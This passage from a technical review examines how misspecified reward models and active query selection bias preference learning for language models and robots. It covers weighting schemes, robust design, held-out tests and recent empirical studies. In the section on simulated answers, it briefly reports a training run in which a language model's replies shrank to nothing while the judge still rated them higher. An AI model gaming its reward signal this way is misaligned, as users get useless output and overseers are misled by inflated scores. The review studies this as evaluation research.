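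Another possible target is the current policy. In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from replies by an early version of the assistant, and becomes less accurate as training changes the replies. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a change of distribution under a misspecified reward model. Their remedy needs no new answers. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with a weight for each pair of replies *a* and *b* of

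w = [π(a) × π(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)]

where π is the probability that the current assistant writes a reply and π₁ is the probability under the early version. They then continue training the assistant and repeat the process.

A larger reward model judged the summaries in place of humans. On a summarisation task with a model of about a billion parameters, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time. With three rounds of the new method, this rose to 73.6 per cent. But the weighting may account for little of the gain. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. They also changed the penalty that keeps the assistant close to a reference model by updating the reference after each round. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised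 the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 68.6 per cent with two rounds and 71.7 per cent with three.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses the same target but a different technique. It adapts the reward model to the assistant's latest replies during training and reports that this speeds up training.

Weighting the ratings to match the current policy makes the reward model accurate where the optimiser is working, but it can also recreate the narrow data that caused the problem. If the learner follows A, a target consisting only of A gives every rating of B zero weight, even if there are thousands of them, and the fit returns to θ = 1. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their correction does not guarantee finding the best policy.

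A broad target avoids this problem, but the best fit over a wide range of cases doesn't always lead to the best decision. Esponda and Pouzo's worker made a worse choice with tax bills from all incomes than with bills from incomes near the best one, and equal shares led to the wrong option in one of the two mixed populations.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, instead weight errors in the reward by how much they would change the policy. They study comparisons judged mostly by a language model, whose errors may cancel out in one mix of questions but not in another. Suppose a judge favours the longer reply by 10 percentage points too much in essays and 10 too little in code. In an equal mix, the average error is zero. If an active learner takes 80 per cent of its comparisons from essays, the average error is 6 points in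 favour of longer replies. Reweighting to the equal mix would bring the average back to zero, but Du and colleagues estimate the judge's bias alongside the human reward and choose comparisons that help to separate the two.

In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the method had 29.1 per cent lower regret than a version that chose comparisons without allowing for the judge's bias. Both versions weighted errors by their effect on the policy, so the result doesn't show how much that weighting contributed. The weighting also relies on a reward model fitted to earlier answers, and the theory assumes human preferences follow a linear reward. If a learner misjudges the policies because its reward class is wrong, it could misjudge which errors matter for the same reason.

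The target doesn't always have to be exact. In the A/B example, B needs only a little over a quarter of the weight. But whoever sets the target has to give substantial weight to a policy that the learner's model ranks last.

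## Correcting it by changing the queries, the model or the checks

Importance weights can only rebalance answers the learner already has. Other remedies change which questions it asks, how it fits the answers, which rewards it can represent, or how its developers test the result.

### Questions that resemble the target

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a learner's average squared error on the target distribution into three parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the member of the class that fits best on the target distribution, and f̂ the function the learner has fitted. Then

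error = average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term is the misspecification error, which no choice of questions can reduce. The second is the estimation error, the distance between the learner's fit and the best available fit. The third is an interaction, which is positive when the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel.

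In the A/B example with equal target shares, the best fit is θ = −1. If only a tenth of a learner's ratings are about B, it fits θ = 0.6.

| Policy | True reward f* | Best fit f̄ | Learner's fit f̂ | f̄ − f* | f̂ − f̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −2 | 1.6 | −3.2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −0.6 | −2 | −1.6 | 3.2 |

The misspecification error is 4, the estimation error is 2.56 and the interaction is 0, which add up to the 6.56 calculated earlier. For linear rewards the interaction always averages to zero because f̄ is a least-squares fit, but for other reward classes it may not.

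The individual products still contain useful information. For B, the best fit lies between the learner's prediction and the truth, so moving the prediction towards the best fit also moves it towards the truth. For A, moving towards the best fit moves the prediction away from the truth. Tang and colleagues call questions like the one about B de-amplifying, and their criterion favours them. It multiplies three factors:

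- **Informative:** the expected information gain about the parameters.
- **Representative:** 1 − λ × (mismatch after the question / mismatch before it), where the mismatch is a distance between the questions asked so far and a sample from the target distribution.
- **De-amplifying:** a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the gap between the learner's prediction and that of a second model. The second model stands in for the unknown f̄. It learns from the same answers, with a penalty for coming too close to the learner's own predictions.

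After ten ratings of A, a question about A and a question about B have the same expected information gain, so the representative factor decides between them. None of the questions so far have been about B, and its target share is 50 per cent, so asking about B reduces the mismatch by 18 per cent, while asking about A leaves it unchanged. With λ at 1, the question about A scores zero and the learner asks about B.

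The third factor is less reliable because it uses only the size of the gap. The gap is 1.6 for both policies, so this factor doesn't distinguish B, the de-amplifying policy, from the other. Tang and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough gap guarantees a de-amplifying question, but the argument works only if the two errors have the same sign. For example, if the truth is 0 and the best fit predicts 1, predictions of 7 and −5 are equally far from the best fit, but only the 7 is on the de-amplifying side.

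Their simplest experiment fits a straight line to the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x² using ten noisy measurements between −4 and 4. The best line has an average squared error of about 5.7 over that range. Under a linear model, measurements at the two ends are expected to be the most informative, but a learner that measured only there would have an error of 34.1 even without noise. The extra 28.4 is all estimation error. Over 20 runs, choosing questions by the informative and representative factors together gave lower error than choosing them by information gain alone or at random, and adding the third factor lowered it further. The interaction is zero for straight lines, so that last improvement must have come from lower estimation error.

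The other two experiments involved locating two sound sources and choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the main comparisons, the three-part criterion had the lowest error although its questions were the least representative. Unrepresentative questions can still lead to a low error. In the straight-line problem, for example, noise-free measurements at just −2.31 and 2.31 would produce the best line exactly, even though two points are far from an even spread.

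The results depend heavily on the settings, and there is no established way to choose them. With λ at 0.25 and a more strongly curved true function, both new criteria did worse than choosing questions at random. The best threshold for the de-amplifying factor was 0.5 in the straight-line problem and 10 in one version of the blood-sampling problem. All three experiments measured prediction error, so they don't show whether the new criteria lead to better policies.

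This remedy addresses the mismatch between the questions and the target distribution before the learner asks its questions. It therefore avoids the very large weights that importance weighting can give a few answers. But someone still has to specify the target distribution, and the pool still has to contain questions about B.

### Preparing for less informative answers

An alternative is to assume the model is wrong and choose questions that would still be useful in the worst case. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) sets this up as a game. The learner picks a way of choosing questions, and an imaginary opponent then changes the joint probabilities of parameters and answers to make the questions as uninformative as possible. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the changed probabilities and the learner's model can't exceed a set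 amount, because without that limit the opponent could make every answer pure noise.

For a fixed trade-off between the learner's gain and the opponent's budget, the worst-case gain from a question is a quantity called Sibson's α-mutual information:

gain = α/(α − 1) × log(the sum over answers y of [the sum over θ of P(θ) × P(y | θ)^α]^(1/α))

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the opponent's budget grows. The formula becomes the ordinary expected information gain as α approaches 1, and the gain from every question falls to zero as α approaches 0. The same analysis gives a cautious rule for learning from an answer, in which the learner raises the likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' theorem.

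In the thermostat example, where a household chose between a warm evening and a cheap one, setting α to 0.5 lowers the expected gain from 0.47 bits to 0.28. If the household picks the warm evening, the probability that it values warmth rises to 73 per cent instead of 88.

This protects against answers that are less informative than the model predicts, but not against the fault in the A/B example. The learner still assumes that B's reward is the negative of A's, however much it discounts each rating. With normally distributed noise, raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 has the same effect as assuming ten times the noise variance, the adjustment considered earlier, which only delays the learner's near-certainty about A. The robust gain is the same for both policies, so it gives the learner no reason to ask about B.

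Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In a straight-line regression where the data had more extreme values than the model assumed, lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the typical error in the parameters from 0.68 to 0.46 with random measurements. With optimally chosen measurements, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. In this regression, most of the benefit of lowering α came from more cautious updating, and very little came from choosing better measurements.

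The other problem was a trial that divides 100 people between two versions of a product. The ordinary criterion gave one version to 41 people and the other to 59, with a typical error of 0.106 in the estimated success rates. With α at 0.147, the robust criterion reduced the error to 0.071 but gave everybody the same version. This may be a good way to reduce the average error, but it won't help find the better version because it produces no data on the other one.

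*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) also makes the choice of questions and the updating more robust, by replacing the likelihood with a loss function. In the same trial with the same α, its criterion assigned 39 people to the version that the maximin criterion dropped, and the error was only slightly higher, at 0.076.

The maximin method needs no knowledge of the target distribution. Its drawbacks are that the questions it selects are conservative, the computation is heavy for all but simple models, and the user has to choose α before seeing any data. Abdulsamad and colleagues leave as an open question how to adjust α as answers come in.

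### Fitting only where two functions clearly differ

Disagreement-based regression leaves the questions alone and changes the fitting. Amortila and colleagues designed it to prevent the misspecification amplification that least squares can suffer. Their method compares each function f with every rival g, but only on cases where the two predictions differ by at least τ. It chooses the f that minimises

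the largest value, over all g, of the average of W × [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²]

where W is 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier illustration of amplification, the true value was 0.5 everywhere. The good function predicted 0.55, while the bad one predicted 0.5 on most of the range and 0.74 on the first 4 per cent. The class was within ε = 0.05 of the truth, and the recommended τ is 3ε, or 0.15. On most of the range the two functions differ by 0.05, which is less than τ, so the method ignores those cases. On the first 4 per cent they differ by 0.19, and the good function's squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.0576 for the bad one. The bad function's many small gains elsewhere no longer offset this large error, so the method picks the good function.

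With τ = 3ε, the average squared error on the target distribution is, with high probability, at most

17ε² + a constant × C log(N/δ)/n

The density ratio C no longer multiplies the misspecification term, so that part of the error stays bounded no matter how unusual the target cases are. C still multiplies the other term, so the learner needs more answers when the target cases are rare in its data. A variant reduces the 17 to 10, but its second term shrinks more slowly.

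The guarantee is useful only if ε is small compared with the differences between policies. In the A/B example ε is 2, so τ would be 6. For any two values of θ between −3 and 1, the predictions differ by at most 4, so the method treats all those values as equally good, even though some favour A and others favour B.

The answer can also be hard to compute. A class of 1,000 functions has about a million ordered pairs to compare, which is manageable, but a neural network has far too many possible settings to list. The usual alternative is to improve the fit in small steps by following the slope of the objective. That is difficult here because W jumps between 0 and 1 as the predictions change, and the objective can have many separate valleys. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable in its present form.

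They also apply it to learning a policy from recorded experience, and show that the loss from misspecification no longer grows with the density ratio. But that result requires the recorded data to cover the situations that every policy in the class would reach, and a learner locked in to A doesn't have such data.

### A richer reward class

Enlarging the reward class removes the misspecification if the larger class contains the true reward. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) tested this in simulations of assistive robots, such as devices that help people walk. A simulated user compared the outcomes of two device settings, and the learner inferred how the user valued eight such outcomes. The true rewards were curved functions of the outcomes.

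A linear reward model's error rate on held-out comparisons levelled off above 10 per cent, while that of a Gaussian process, which can represent curved rewards, kept falling. Both learners chose questions by the same rule, so the difference came from the type of reward model. After 1,000 questions, the Gaussian process mispredicted about 6 to 8 per cent of comparisons, even when the simulated users' rewards came from families of functions that it did not assume.

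A more flexible model needs more questions. The Gaussian process needed 413 questions to get down to 10 per cent with the best of three rules for choosing them, and would have needed 958 with random questions. At the two minutes per question that Park and Collins assume, answering 413 questions would take a person almost 14 hours.

However, a flexible function can't make up for a missing input. Leaving out an outcome that the user cared about increased the error sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes increased it only modestly. Park and Collins therefore suggest keeping any outcome that plausibly matters, without adding measurements indiscriminately.

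A richer model class doesn't supply the missing ratings, so whether it removes the bias or only postpones it depends on what the learner does where it has none. With the constant term, the A/B learner remains uncertain about B and eventually queries it, which removes the bias. If it stops before collecting those ratings, its estimate for B depends on its prior.

The learner's uncertainty can also be wrong. Suppose it uses the answers it has collected to estimate how much rewards vary. It rates ten slightly different versions of A, gets scores between 0.95 and 1.05, and concludes that rewards rarely differ by more than a few hundredths. It then assigns almost no probability to B's true reward of 3, although the class contains it. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) proves that a related failure can be permanent for expected improvement, a method that chooses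 the measurement with the largest expected gain over the best result so far. The search converges on the optimum if the learner fixes a suitable Gaussian process prior in advance, but on some smooth functions it never converges if the learner estimates the prior's parameters from its own measurements in the standard way. The paper also gives safer estimates that restore convergence.

A large class can also lead an active learner to waste more questions. As Park and Collins increased the number of outcomes, a rule based on information gain went from needing fewer questions than random choice to needing more. They suspect that the rule favored questions about regions with little data, where competing extrapolations differed.

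A richer class of reward functions can let more answers correct an otherwise permanent error, if the class contains the true reward and the learner's uncertainty leads it to ask for those answers. A richer class does not correct a wrong model of how people answer.

### Finding what the teaching left unsettled

A learner may have the right features and still be confidently wrong about how much some of them matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that first learns from demonstrations. Somebody showing it how to carry a mug may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot could then conclude that distance from people doesn't matter.

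The method first sorts the features into three groups. It uses patterns of variation in the demonstrations to infer which features the teacher controlled well and which the teaching left unsettled, and a language model to pick out features irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the unsettled ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain. Because most of its uncertainty is now about the unsettled features, most of its questions are about them.

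In simulations with two robot tasks, the reward learned with this method picked out better trajectories than the one learned with standard active learning, by 13.0 per cent on average after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. The method also beat a version that asked about the same features but kept the beliefs from the demonstrations, so asking about the right features was not enough while the robot's beliefs about them were still wrong.

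Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 participants, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study did not test whether the robot could sort them itself. In simulations where it had to, it sometimes put a well-taught feature in the unsettled group. It then discarded good information and had to ask more questions to recover it.

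Explanations can also go wrong. In simulations with one unsettled feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated people attended only to that feature, so their answers didn't show how to weigh it against the others.

This method removes false confidence about features the learner already has. It assumes a linear reward and a complete list of relevant features, so it would not reveal that the A/B model lacks a constant or that a thermostat's model needs the distance from 70°F as a feature.

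### Testing with random questions

These remedies don't show whether a particular reward model needs one. A simple check is to set aside some randomly chosen comparisons that are not used in training or in choosing later questions. They should include policies the learner has dismissed and some that were never candidates.

Suppose the reward model expects people to agree with its choices 90 per cent of the time on 100 such comparisons, and they agree on 75. If the model were right, the standard error would be

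√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The shortfall is 15 points, or five standard errors. A correct model would do this badly less than once in 50,000 tests.

The result shows that something is wrong with the model, but the policy may still be right. If people's choices follow the rewards half as closely as the model assumes, so that β is 0.5 instead of 1, they will choose an option to which the model gives a 90 per cent probability only 75 per cent of the time, but the ranking of policies will not change.

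Splitting the comparisons into groups helps distinguish the two cases. Suppose 80 of them involve only policies like those the learner asked about, and people agree with the model on 72, or 90 per cent. The other 20 include policies the learner dismissed, and people agree with the model on 3, or 15 per cent. Extra noise pulls agreement towards 50 per cent but not below it, so the lower figure means that the model usually ranks these pairs the wrong way round.

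If all 100 comparisons had come from the region the learner had already asked about, people would have agreed with the model on about 90 and it would have passed. Holding answers back from training doesn't help if they have the same gap as the training data. In the example from Amortila and colleagues, the bad function would again score better on a fresh sample from the training distribution.

Safety rules can narrow a test in the same way. Merker and colleagues point out that a filter on a real robot lets people see only acceptable behaviour, and that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. They showed participants simulated clips instead, an approach that can also test dismissed policies without deploying them.

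The difficulty of the test comparisons also matters. Park and Collins balanced their test set with equal numbers of pairs from four ranges of reward difference. Their learner took 413 questions to reach 10 per cent error on this set, but only about 50 on a set without the closer pairs. A developer who tested only easy pairs would have approved the reward model far too early. In practice nobody knows the true reward differences, so a developer would have to balance the set by predicted difference or by policy.

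Collecting 100 comparisons is cheap for a chat assistant, at about a dollar each, but takes more than three hours for a walking device, at two minutes each. If the model fails the test, the developer can add the test answers to the training data, but must then collect new ones for the next test.

In the A/B example, ten comparisons would be enough. After ten ratings of A, the learner's best estimate implies that a person will prefer A about 86 per cent of the time, but someone who follows the Bradley–Terry rule will prefer it only 12 per cent of the time.

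Random comparisons are much worse at finding rare faults. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a loose carpet in 1 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model wrongly favours crossing it. A sample of 100 random comparisons has a 37 per cent chance of including no such case. If one does appear, a disagreement on it changes the agreement rate by one percentage point, a third of a standard error. Even if people agree with the model on only 10 per cent of the carpet cases, overall agreement falls from 90 to 89.2 per cent, and that drop would reach two standard errors only after about 5,600 comparisons.

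However, the optimiser selects whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, so the final policy may cross the carpet on every trip. Comparing its behaviour with that of other policies would then expose the fault quickly, because the formerly rare case would appear in every clip of the final policy.

That extra test finds behaviour that the model overrates, but a good policy that the model underrates is harder to find. In the earlier problem with more than a million policies, 100 comparisons can include at most 200 policies, so a random test has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the best one. A random test can still reveal a fault that affects many dismissed policies, such as a missing constant or feature, but it will probably miss a fault that affects only the best policy.

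## Evidence from robots, simulators and language models

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compared ways of choosing which pairs of items to ask about when training a language model or a simulated robot. They were designed to get better results from fewer answers, not to test whether targeted questions do harm when the model is wrong. Their results still indicate how dependable active learning's advantage is and which kinds of harm such experiments could detect.

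### Random selection in online training

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which a judge compares pairs of replies from the current model. One version of the training picked pairs at random. The active version chose the prompts on which the model's replies were most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The prompts came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples per task. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

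The measure of success was how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the same model before DPO. Active selection did worse than random selection in all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge. For example, with the full GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7 per cent of the time after random selection and 49.0 per cent after active selection. With the three reward models as judges, active selection was ahead in 10 of 21 comparisons. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round.

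Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in training. In one harmlessness test, models trained on randomly selected data lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks, with very large differences between runs, while models trained on actively selected data lost nothing. But in a test with another model on UltraFeedback, the models trained on actively selected data lost 9.4 points and the others gained slightly.

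The active rule here favoured pairs of replies between which the model already predicted a large difference, whether or not the answer would help to identify a better policy, so it was not policy-targeted. Both active and random selection could choose only among the current model's replies, so both would miss any better kind of behaviour that those replies left out.

### Good replies and useful pairs

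In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested rules that come much closer to policy-targeted queries. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote replies, a reward model estimated their quality with some uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two of them. A large language model then scored both replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness, and the reply with the higher average counted as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice on each finished dataset, once as a reward model and once as an assistant using DPO.

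One of the rules, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions from the posterior and picks the best reply under each, much as IDRL finds its candidate policies. Double reversed Thompson sampling picks the best reply under one draw and the worst under the other. The table shows the percentage-point gain in benchmark score over the untrained starting model.

| Selection rule | Assistant | Reward model |
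|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One large and one small model from the same family | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling and another rule that looks for the best reply did worse than random selection on both measures. Both rules found good replies, as intended, but often paired two strong ones. The reward model trained on those pairs was then tested on a benchmark with a wider range of replies. Sampling bias could explain its low score, but so could the weak signal from comparing replies of similar quality. When the training method was changed from DPO to IPO or SimPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling both did much better, but only with large datasets.

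Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs with a large difference in quality produced better assistants than 60,000 random pairs. This is surprising under the Bradley–Terry model, where a lopsided comparison carries little information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate differences for that reason, and point out that you learn little about either player from a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. In the last row of the table, always pairing the same two models gave the best assistant and by far the worst reward model, so a study that measured only the assistant would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured only the reward model.

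### Matching the questions to the policy

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) change how the model generates the replies that people compare, because fitting comparisons and improving a policy are slightly different tasks. Bradley–Terry choice rates barely change once a preference is strong, so an error in a large reward difference has little effect on the training loss. But it can matter as much for the policy's expected reward as the same error in a small difference.

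PILAF compensates by generating such pairs more often. Half the time, both replies come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model, and the other from a version moved back towards it. The exact form of the method multiplies a pair's frequency by a factor inversely proportional to the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the predicted reward difference. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and about 0.105 at a difference of 2, so the factor is about 2.4 times as large at a difference of 2.

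Feng and colleagues prove that training on these pairs moves the policy, to a first approximation, in the direction that most improves its true objective. The proof assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry rule, because the boost has to cancel the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. Their further result about accuracy when there are many answers also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

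In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned from HH-RLHF prompts. A reward model of the same size gave all the preference labels under the Bradley–Terry assumption and scored the final policies. The objective was the average reward minus a tenth of the divergence from the reference model. When the model wrote replies to all the prompts before each round of training, PILAF scored −12.30 and ordinary sampling −13.68. PILAF also reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent less training. When the model wrote new replies at every step, PILAF scored −6.42 and ordinary sampling −7.11. Most of this smaller gain came from staying closer to the reference model, since the rewards were almost equal.

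Feng and colleagues also started from a model that had overfitted an older dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference while its reward improved less and less. PILAF ended with a higher reward and much less divergence from the reference. Of all the experiments in these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a learner can escape from a bad starting policy, but the learner had the correct response model throughout.

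In *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the active rule selects pairs unlike those already labelled, comparing them by how each would change the model's parameters. In every round, the model wrote three replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the rule picked 50. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers to questions. Reward models trained on human preferences provided the labels and scored the results.

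ActiveDPO generally earned a higher average reward than the alternatives, including random selection, although in one test it did about as well as they did. An older active rule, on which Oh and colleagues based theirs, did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that selecting for large estimated differences helps early on, when many of the estimates are wrong and the answers correct them, but that the answers add little later, when the estimates are mostly right.

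### Simulated and human answers about robots

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* used both simulated and human answers. The simulated answers followed the Bradley–Terry rule and covered 12 tasks, including running robots, a robot hand and mazes. It tested five methods of estimating uncertainty, each with 60 questions about pairs of short clips, chosen either by information gain or at random. Three of the five predicted held-out answers significantly better when the questions were chosen by information gain. The paper's own method also did better with those questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

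When a crowd of people answered the questions, all five methods predicted poorly and active questions gave no advantage. Switching from simulated to human answers does not isolate the effect of a wrong response model, because the human answers may also have been noisier. The researchers did not report policies trained on the crowd's answers. Policies trained on rewards learned from simulated answers performed about equally well, even though the reward models clearly differed in accuracy.

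### Labels and measures compared

| Study | Source of the labels | Could the reward class represent the true reward? | Measure of success | Active or targeted against random or ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Other models | Not tested | Policy, scored by the judge, plus general benchmarks | Worse with GPT-5 judges, mixed with others |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Another model | Not tested | Reward accuracy and policy, on separate benchmarks | Much better or worse, depending on the rule |
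| Feng and colleagues | Another model, under Bradley–Terry | Assumed in part of the theory, not tested in the experiments | Policy, scored by the model that gave the labels | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | Other models, trained on human labels | Not tested | Policy, scored by the model that gave the labels | Usually better |
| *Subspace Inference*, simulated answers | Simulator, under Bradley–Terry | Probably closely, but not tested | Reward accuracy and policy | More accurate for three of five methods, with similar policies |
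| *Subspace Inference*, crowd answers | People | Doubtful, because the answers are pooled | Reward accuracy | No better |

The only test in which people answered the questions did not measure the policy. In most of the other rows, the "true reward" is a second model's score. A large network can probably come close to another network's ranking, so these studies provide little evidence about reward classes that are too simple to match the true reward.

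Theoretical work often assumes away the problem of sampling bias. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) assume that their class of reward models contains the true reward, and they direct questions to pairs whose order is still in doubt. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, with a reward difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is about 200 labels, compared with 10,000 for a rule that reduces uncertainty about every pair equally. Their method needs fewer labels because it ignores pairs whose order the model already predicts with confidence, which is safe only if those predictions are right. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the final assistant.

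### What simulated answers can't reveal

If an experimenter simulates answers using the same rule that the learner assumes, the learner's response model is guaranteed to be correct. In the earlier example, a correct but plain reply is worth 2 and a mistaken but confident one is worth 1. Simulated people who follow Bradley–Terry choose the correct reply 73 per cent of the time, but the people in the example, who are impressed by a confident tone, choose it only 38 per cent of the time. A learner tested on the simulated people would rank the replies correctly, and the test would give no sign that real people's answers would lead it to reverse the ranking.

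Adding noise to the labels doesn't help if the noise also follows the learner's model of how labels are produced. In the simulated robot tasks, about 5 to 15 per cent of the labels favoured the worse clip. But under the Bradley–Terry model, such mistakes occur mostly when two clips are almost equally good, as the learner's model predicts.

Labels from another model can depart from Bradley–Terry, but Melikidze and colleagues collected theirs in a way that limits the possible departures. Their judge scored each reply separately, so apart from ties, all its choices for a prompt fit a single ranking. Such choices satisfy the strong-transitivity condition, so they can't produce the result seen in the mixed population, where dropping the weakest option changed the winner.

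In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, GPT-5 compared the two replies directly, so its choices didn't have to fit a single ranking. Active selection did worse in all six of those tests, which could happen if the response model was wrong. However, GPT-5 also scored the final policies, so any bias toward the wrong qualities would have raised the scores as well as distorting the labels. Another of their runs shows how far a judge's score can differ from a policy's true value. During training against a safety-focused reward model, a language model's replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled replies were empty. The judge still preferred the trained model more than 70 per cent of the time.

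Experimenters can use simulations to reveal these problems by breaking the learner's assumptions. They can choose a true reward outside the learner's reward class to test the effect of a class that is too simple. They can also test the effect of a wrong response model by generating answers from a different rule than the one the learner assumes, as Sloman and colleagues did with gambles.

### Other reasons for a null result

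Active selection may fail to beat random selection for reasons unrelated to bias. Oh and colleagues suggest that their models had already learned most of what they needed before DPO, so better questions could add little. They also suggest that the models' own replies were varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. They tested only one active selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and they did not vary either suspected cause separately.

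Noisy answers also reduce the benefit of choosing questions well. In the thermostat example, the question about a warm or a cheap evening has an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. If the household's choices followed its rewards half as closely, the gain would be only 0.16 bits. A useless question gives zero bits in both cases, so the advantage of the good question shrinks by about two-thirds. Lin and colleagues expect active methods to perform similarly on very noisy data, and expect smaller differences with larger models.

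Some comparisons are too small to show whether active selection helps or harms. In one harmlessness test by Oh and colleagues, random selection had a win rate of 60.9 per cent and active selection 61.5 per cent. With three runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a real effect of 3 points in either direction could easily have been missed. Active selection might also both save labels and introduce a bias, with the two effects cancelling out.

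Testing with several different numbers of labels would help distinguish these explanations, because a disadvantage caused by noise or too few labels should shrink as more are collected, while one caused by a wrong model can persist or grow.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would compare policy-targeted and random questions, each with a correct and an incorrect model of how people answer. All four versions would have the same budget, pool of questions, starting point and training method, and the experimenter would judge each final policy by its true value. Using simulated people would make that value measurable, because the experimenter knows their rewards. Ideally, the simulated people would stay the same and only the learner's assumptions about them would change, so that the wrong model doesn't also come with harder questions or noisier answers.

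The earlier population with options *a*, *b* and *c*, where the majority slightly prefers *a* but *b* has the highest mean reward, shows what such an experiment could find. The right model fits separate rewards for the majority and the minority and knows which group gave each answer. The wrong one fits a single set of rewards to everybody. With enough answers, the mean reward of the chosen option would be:

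| | Random questions | Policy-targeted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right response model | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong response model | 4 | 1.2 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the rows in the effect of targeting:

(1.2 − 4) − (4 − 4) = −2.8

Comparing only the two versions with the wrong model would also give −2.8 here, but in general that comparison would mix the harm with any benefit that targeting has under a correct model. Comparing only the two targeted versions would include any harm that the wrong model causes regardless of which questions are asked.

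The effect depends heavily on the choice of population. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, dropping the weakest reply improves the result from 4.5 to 5, so the same calculation gives +0.5. If a confident tone added the same bonus in every comparison, both kinds of question would lead to the same mistake and the calculation would give zero. The experiment therefore needs many populations, and should report both the average effect and how often targeting causes a large loss.

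Whether a study finds harm also depends on how many comparisons it uses. In the *a*, *b* and *c* example, the targeted learner switched to the wrong option only after about 850 comparisons in total, so a study that stopped at 500 would find no harm.

The random questions must cover the whole pool, including policies the learner has dismissed. The task must also be one where a wrong reward leads to a worse policy. *Subspace Inference* checks this by training one policy on the true reward and another with every reward set to zero. If the two perform equally well, the task can't reveal a bad reward model. This can happen when a policy learns from recordings of experts, because it can do well by copying the experts.

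The experiment would need more runs than most of these studies used. If the effect were as large as the standard deviation between runs, about 32 runs of each of the four versions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. Oh and colleagues used three runs per condition, and the robot policies in *Subspace Inference* had five.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. The gambles experiment compared adaptive and random questions under a right and a wrong response model, but measured predictions of people's choices rather than the value of a policy. The IDRL experiments measured the true value of the final policy, but did not deliberately give the learner a wrong response model. *Subspace Inference* tested active and random questions with both simulated and human answers, but trained policies only on rewards learned from the simulated answers.

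Repeating the experiment with people is harder because nobody knows their true rewards. One solution is to give participants a goal with a measurable result, such as getting a robot to put a block in a bowl, and ask them to compare short clips of its attempts. *Subspace Inference* already uses recordings of real robot arms, labelled by whether each attempt succeeded, but it generates the preferences from those labels. If people compared the clips instead, the success rate of the final policy would measure its value without relying on their answers or another model's evaluation.
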